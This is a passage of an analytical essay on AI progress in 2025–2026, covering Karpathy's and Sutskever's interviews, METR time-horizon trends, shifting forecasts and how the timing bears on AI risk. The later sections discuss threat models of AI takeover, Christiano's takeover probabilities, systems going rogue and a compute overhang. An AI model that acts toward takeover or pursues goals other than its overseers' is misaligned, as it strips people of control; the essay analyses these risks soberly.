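|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 10 | 2 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 3 | 90% |

The last column is not part of Karpathy's argument. It assumes that failures are independent and that an agent cannot recover from one, so it underestimates real agents. It still shows that steady work on reliability can produce a sudden change in usefulness. Under its assumptions, an agent with one nine of reliability per step (90%) almost never finishes a 100-step job, while an agent with three (99.9%) finishes about 90% of the time. The march of nines is therefore a better argument that useful agents will take a long time to arrive than that they will arrive gradually.

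Patel objected that language models already have the general understanding that self-driving engineers had to build from scratch, and that a copy of a model costs far less than a car. Karpathy agreed that software spreads much more easily than machines, but was less sure how much the models understood. He pointed out that bad code can also do enormous damage, such as leaking the personal data of millions of people.

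Karpathy expected economic growth to stay near 2 percent a year even with AGI, which he defined as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones on gross domestic product (GDP) and found no visible change, because each spread slowly and merged into the existing trend. He saw AI as another stage in the same long process of automation.

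Patel replied that AGI would be labour, not another tool for workers. Billions of additional minds could start companies and invent things. He noted that places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen had sustained growth above 10 percent for decades when they had plenty of people and room to catch up, and that the Industrial Revolution had raised growth from about 0.2 to 2 percent without any one decisive invention. An economy doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent growth and in less than four at 20 percent. Karpathy doubted the historical records and thought Patel was assuming a sudden jump to a complete human mind in a computer.

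Patel's argument is stronger if AGI meets Karpathy's own definition. A system that can do any job removes the shortage of skilled people that limits growth, whether it arrives suddenly or gradually. Karpathy's 2 percent growth is more plausible for the years before that, when AI can do some tasks and people still have to do the rest.

### Sutskever and the better student

Sutskever's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, followed on 25 November 2025. He divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, when people tried out many ideas, and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, when companies could reliably improve models by adding data and computing power. But pre-training data is finite, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was returning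 to research, "just with big computers".

Sutskever was puzzled that models could do so well on hard tests yet have so little economic effect. He said that a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user points out the second. He suggested that RL might be making models too single-minded. He also suspected that researchers, wanting good scores at launch, designed training tasks that resembled the tests. If models carry little of what they learn from those tasks over to other work, their scores will overstate their usefulness.

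Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

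Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. The question matters because a lifetime of other experience might do for a person what pre-training does for a model. Sutskever answered that some people simply have "it", which doesn't explain the difference. He gave a better answer when they discussed childhood, saying that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pre-training and knows much less than a model, but avoids mistakes that models make.

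Part of the difference might come from a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. It is written V(s) = E[R | s], where R is the final score and s is the present situation. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and need not finish the game to learn from it. Similarly, a model that gives up on an approach after a thousand steps could learn immediately not to start down that path. This addresses Karpathy's straw problem. Sutskever thought emotions might serve as a value function in people, and he recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks.

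Still, he thought a value function would only make RL more efficient, since anything it made possible could also be done without it, more slowly. He thought the fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they do much worse on tasks unlike those they met in training. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, because our ancestors needed those skills for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and evolution can't have prepared them specifically for those. Sutskever inferred that humans have a better general method of learning, which proves that such a method is possible. He allowed that brain cells might do more computing than researchers think, which would make the method harder to copy.

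The argument is reasonable but loose, because it relies on everyday comparisons rather than measurements of how much practice a person and a model each need to learn the same new skill. Sutskever had ideas about the underlying principle but would not disclose them, so nobody could check them. He also had a stake in the conclusion, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion to pursue a different technical approach from its larger rivals. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away.

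### Neither man described a stall

The title of Ojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era* sums up the common reading of Sutskever's interview. Sutskever had encouraged that reading by predicting that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", but in the next sentence he said he expected them to keep improving without becoming what he was looking for. He thought companies using them could earn stupendous revenue, though perhaps not profits. On 28 November he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and progress would not stall, but "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reported this as a retreat, but he had already said most of it in the interview.

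Karpathy was more explicit, calling recent progress rapid and himself optimistic. He expected enough demand for the computing power that companies were building. He objected to the very short timelines he kept reading online, some of which he attributed to fundraising. Neither interview supports the claim that capabilities had stalled, and Karpathy's is mild evidence against a bubble.

The two men differed, however, on what was needed. Karpathy expected most of the progress to come from accumulated engineering. He had once rebuilt Yann LeCun's 1989 neural network and found that applying 33 years of algorithmic improvements halved its errors. To go further, he needed ten times the training data and more computing power. In his experience no single factor dominates, and progress comes from "everything plus 20%". Sutskever believed that a principle was missing, and that until someone found it,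 current methods would keep improving the wrong kind of model.

Karpathy's and Sutskever's forecasts overlap, so the date when a human-like learner arrives may not settle who was right, and how models improve before then would be better evidence. If Karpathy is right, agents should gradually become employable as data, algorithms and reliability improve. If Sutskever is right, models could become superhuman at one trained skill after another and still be slow to learn an unfamiliar job.

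### What the models of 2026 could do

Karpathy's judgement of coding agents was the first to go out of date. Willison (2026) wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, and that they could suddenly handle many much harder coding problems. Karpathy agreed in a March podcast interview covered by Fortune (2026), placing the tipping point in his own work in December 2025, two months after he had told Patel that autocomplete suited him best. He said he now felt nervous about not being at the forefront of the field.

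The table of nines suggests how this could happen so fast. The Transcript Desk's *Why AI Progress Suddenly Feels Real*, an interview with Yann Dubois of OpenAI, likewise attributes it to models making fewer errors per step until they were reliable enough to be useful in practice.

In May 2026 Karpathy joined the pre-training team at Anthropic to help launch a group that uses Claude to accelerate pre-training research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). In October 2025 he had doubted that AI would soon speed up AI research, partly because coding agents were weak. He evidently saw more promise in the tools by the time he took the job, though taking it does not mean he dropped his forecast that a complete digital employee was ten years away.

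Pre-training also did better than the talk of a new age had suggested. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. New mathematical results cannot have been in the training data, so models can do more than repeat familiar patterns. The results don't refute Sutskever's narrower claim, because his first student could also have proved new theorems after enough practice. They show what models can do after vast training in mathematics, but not how quickly models would learn an unfamiliar subject.

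*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses OpenAI's record of the loss of 13 models on text from its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A gain as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one. Raschka (2026) also concluded that progress in pretraining had not stalled, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

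The same record explains the views of the sceptics of 2025, since pre-training at OpenAI had been improving slowly for years. It doesn't explain why the pace changed. Because the scaling law has diminishing returns, the acceleration required either much faster growth in compute or better methods and data. Better methods would fit Sutskever's slogan about research with big computers.

Karpathy had expected datasets to "improve a ton", and *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that they already had. Patel and Han combined the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and attributed a 12-fold gain in computing efficiency to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better models. Their experiments were far smaller than a commercial training run, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

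Loss is also an incomplete measure. Anthropic's loss has fallen too, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss leaves out RL. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the difference to RL, which has achieved a great deal even though Karpathy called it terrible.

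Some evidence suggests that RL's benefits are uneven in the way Sutskever described. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this may be because recent RL training had not focused on that kind of setting.

These results measure what a model can do when it starts a task. None of them measures continual learning, such as whether the model is more useful after six months in the job. An agent can keep notes in a file and reread them, which helps it remember facts and instructions, but Karpathy wanted experience to change the model's weights. Willison (2026) quotes a complaint from the developer Theo Browne that illustrates what is still missing. Browne asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for a video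 game. Two hours later it had stopped to ask which of two obscurely named files one of its own sub-agents should write to. A human assistant who had worked with Browne for a few weeks would have known not to ask. Karpathy's decade ends in 2035 and Sutskever's range begins in 2030, so both forecasts could still be right.

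## What slower progress would mean for the timing and size of AI risk

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how far a slowdown would postpone dangerous AI. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Take a working month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, as an example of a threshold that might matter. The number of doublings between the two is

log₂(10,020 / 137) ≈ 6.2

and the wait is that number times the doubling time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025, or roughly seven months and four and a half. The table compares a doubling time of 4 months, slightly faster than in 2025, with the historical 7 months and with 14 months, half the historical speed. Its last column gives the horizon that each rate predicts for 20 November 2026.

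| Doubling time | Wait from August 2025 | Working month reached | Predicted horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.1 years | August 2027 | 33 hours |
| 7 months | 3.6 years | March 2029 | 10.5 hours |
| 14 months | 7.2 years | October 2032 | 5 hours |

METR published its latest measurements on that November date in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The comparison with the table is loose because METR has changed its set of tasks since 2025, but a 40-hour week is above even the table's fastest row.

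Going from a week to a month takes only about two more doublings, which would take about seven months at the reported rate and 29 months at the slowest rate in the table. A slowdown to that slowest rate starting now would delay the working month by less than two years, compared with about five years if it had started in August 2025.

The arithmetic assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some early doublings required little improvement in the models. The example above starts beyond this easier range.

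Long horizons are also hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There are few very long tasks, and METR has to guess how long a person would need for many of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the fastest rate in the table and 17 months at the slowest.

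A bigger worry is work that no program can score. In its update, METR included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the models' designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. An AI could therefore reach a time horizon of one working month on software tasks and still be unable to run a research project.

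### Would the extra time be useful?

Many people who worry about AI would welcome a plateau because alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, lags behind AI capabilities. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he had not seen a plan likely to make superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at nearly everything, go well if someone built it in 2027. A later arrival would give researchers more time to work on alignment and governments more time to legislate. The delay would lower the risk only if people used the time and could do the work with the weaker models available until then.

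In his interview with Sutskever, Dwarkesh Patel doubted that AI could be made safe mostly by thinking about it. He could not think of another field of engineering where that had worked. Aircraft and the Linux operating system became more reliable because people used them and fixed the failures they found.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a further reason for doubt in November 2026. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's hope that AI systems will find the solution themselves while rapidly improving one another. If so, a year without strong models is worth much less to alignment research than a year with them.

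Other safety work can go ahead now. Christiano wanted AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they could protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence during its development, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Improving security takes engineers and time, and drafting a law takes time too. Christiano also expected that grading models' work better during training would help for the next few generations of models.

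Extra time to prepare for AI risks is valuable, but a plateau is a poor way to get it. A company that pauses deliberately can decide what it must finish before resuming, whereas a plateau ends when somebody finds a way to restart progress, whether or not anyone is ready. By then, slower competitors may have caught up with the leaders, so more organisations would have to coordinate.

### A late idea and a compute overhang

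If Sutskever is right that current methods lack a basic principle of learning, and companies keep building data centres while they search for it, slower progress could make dangerous AI arrive later but more suddenly. The longer the search takes, the more computing power a new method could use at once, and the larger the resulting jump in ability. This stock of computing power is called a compute overhang. If computing power doubled every year, a method found after two years would have four times today's computing power available, and one found after seven years would have 128 times.

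Some of what Sutskever told Patel supports this argument, though he did not make it himself. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each used at most 64, which he thought might equal about two current chips. He concluded that proving an idea does not take the largest computers, although they still help in building the best possible system. A small team could therefore make the discovery, and a large company could then scale it up on machines it already owned.

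The jump might still be less abrupt than the size of the overhang implies. Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard only as people validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Much of the hardware is also being used to serve customers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) because a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from a better algorithm. The revision made a very fast rise to superintelligence less likely in the model.

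Sutskever expected the new kind of AI to start out like an eager 15-year-old, able to learn any job but knowing little, so putting it to work would involve a period of trial and error. Patel replied that copies of it could learn every job in the economy at once and pool what they learned, and that the combined system would in effect be superintelligent even if it never improved its own algorithms. Sutskever accepted that very rapid economic growth was possible but thought its speed hard to predict, because "the world is just really big" and parts of it move slowly.

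Reasoning models are a recent, smaller-scale test of whether a new idea leads to a sudden leap. According to Sutskever, OpenAI's o1 did not need an exceptional amount of computing power, and developers then quickly moved much more of their existing hardware to reinforcement learning. Progress sped up as a result, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps in 2025. This makes a sudden leap from the next idea less likely, though a method that learned as well as a person would be a bigger change than o1.

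A market crash would weaken the overhang argument further. If investors stopped paying for data centres while researchers were still looking for a new method, the stock of hardware would stop growing and begin to age. The existing chips would still be there, though, and a bankrupt owner's might sell cheaply to whoever had the new method. Nvidia's sales were still doubling every year in November 2026, so the overhang, if there is one, is growing.

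### The political use of the GPT-5 disappointment

Slower progress can also make people less willing to prepare. Policymakers who hear that powerful AI is coming soon, and then see a famous product disappoint, may decide that the danger was imaginary rather than that the forecast was a few years early. They would then do less about it, and society would be less ready when the capabilities arrive.

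On 9 August 2025, two days after the GPT-5 launch, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, David Sacks, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks argued that believers in a rapid take-off had expected one model to improve itself and leave the rest behind, but the leading models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were specialising. He said strong competition among five American companies prevented any one of them from gaining too much power. He also thought predictions of mass job loss were overhyped, because people still had to give the models their goals and check their work.

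Sacks praised the progress and allowed that the situation could change, so he was not claiming a plateau. He was also right that no company had pulled away from the rest. But a rapid take-off would begin only when AI could do most AI research, which GPT-5 could not. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from the AI Futures Project, depicted the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). We would therefore expect close competition in August 2025 whether a take-off came in 2027 or never came at all.

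Sacks's critics worried about what officials would do with this reading. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* cited Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that gradual releases help people and institutions adjust to more capable AI. It argued that GPT-5 might have undone much of that work, because its name led people to expect a much larger model, and that Sacks and others now had a false sense of security. In *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Zvi Mowshowitz also feared that Washington would stop treating AGI as a possibility. But he called the launch "the latest talking point", noting that the administration had been pursuing market share for American chips, and had made a deal with the United Arab Emirates, before GPT-5 came out.

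Neither critic identified a decision that GPT-5 had changed. The launch gave officials a new argument for a course they had already chosen, which is a smaller effect than the critics feared. In November 2026, Mowshowitz advised against plans that assume there is time beyond 2027, and also against plans that have no fallback if 2027 passes without the crucial events.

### Karpathy and Sutskever on the danger

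Karpathy expected AI to develop slowly but still thought a "gradual loss of control and understanding" was the most likely outcome. People would add automated systems everywhere until few of them understood the whole. Patel objected that control and understanding are different, since an American president has great power and may understand little. Karpathy accepted the distinction but expected people to lose both.

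Karpathy imagined many increasingly independent systems competing with one another, some of which would go rogue while others fought them off. Individual owners might still control their own systems, but society as a whole would no longer get the outcomes it wanted. Sacks had also foreseen competition among many systems, but he expected it to protect people, quoting the investor Balaji Srinivasan's prediction that a variety of similar models would create a balance of power. Slow progress gives people longer to notice a problem like the one Karpathy described, but also longer to become dependent on systems they can't easily switch off. His scenario is an informed guess, since he compared it to science fiction and did not explain why governments would fail to respond.

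Sutskever said the whole problem of AI was its power. Over the previous year he had come to think it more important to release AI gradually and in advance, because people find it hard to imagine a much more powerful system until they see one. This might change his company's plan to build superintelligence without selling weaker products first. In his view, AI did not yet feel powerful because it made so many mistakes. He predicted that once it felt powerful, developers would become "much more paranoid", fierce competitors would work together on safety, and governments and the public would want to act.

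If he is right, a disappointing model delays companies' caution as well as the danger. Gradual progress would give companies time to become frightened before their systems were beyond control, but a sudden jump after a long plateau might not. There is some sign of the change he predicted. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of AI development. But the signatories were employees, and their companies may not become as cautious.

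Sutskever also said that a model's grasp of human values and its ability to act on them are fragile, and that both weaknesses might be cases of the unreliable generalization he saw in current models. If so, a breakthrough in generalization could both end a plateau and make alignment easier. However, a system could understand what people want in a new situation and still pursue something else. Better generalization would also make the system more powerful, so any remaining fault would do more harm. Sutskever called the questions unanswerable for now and thought it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest systems, though he did not know how.

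### How forecasts moved

GPT-5 was a setback for the fastest forecasts. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025) pointed out that *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85 percent on the SWE-bench coding test by the end of August, when the best actual score was about 75 percent. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour time horizon by then, more than three times GPT-5's. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the measurable quantities in their *AI 2027* scenario had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

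By then they had published later dates, and newspapers had treated the change as a reprieve. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. Kokotajlo said the group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project said several such articles contained substantial errors, including one in the Guardian with nearly the same headline.

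The dates soon moved back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives forecasts for an "automated coder", AI so valuable that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later updates focus on a "superhuman AI researcher", AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| When | Progress compared with *AI 2027* | Forecast |
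|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | – | Automated coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | About 65% of the pace | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | 70–90% of the pace | Superhuman AI researcher: even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | AI's boost to research five months ahead | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 (all authors) |

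The November revision came mainly from one report, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that speedup by November at less than 4 percent.

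An uncertain estimate for one company is weak evidence for such a large change. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written quickly and might have made errors. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought that forecasters should have made a large part of the change months earlier.

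In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, had underestimated it the most, along with the general public. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Most forecasters expected the time horizon for 80 percent success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026.

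Todd attributed many of his own errors to forecasting a pace between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The faster trend continued. Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The forecast for the FrontierMath test was 40 percent and the best model scored 40.7, but the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. According to Todd, most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

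### The date and the disaster

When powerful AI will exist and whether it will cause a catastrophe are separate questions. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave estimates for both in November 2026. He told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

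In his interview with Patel, Christiano put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if development did not slow down. He put the chance of an actual takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If only such a system could take over, and both figures assume the same conditions, then

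P(takeover within a year) = P(system exists) × P(takeover within the year, if it exists)

or 0.10 ≈ 0.33 × 0.30. The 0.30 counts only takeovers within the same year, so the eventual risk from such a system would be higher. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his estimate over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps.

Slower progress directly reduces only the chance that the system exists this year. If that chance fell by half, the one-year risk would fall to about 5 percent, but most of the avoided risk would move to later years unless the system had also become safer. The compute overhang could even make the system more dangerous when it arrived. Christiano's proposed pause would also delay such a system, but its purpose is to give companies time to secure their models so that they could still stop if something went wrong.
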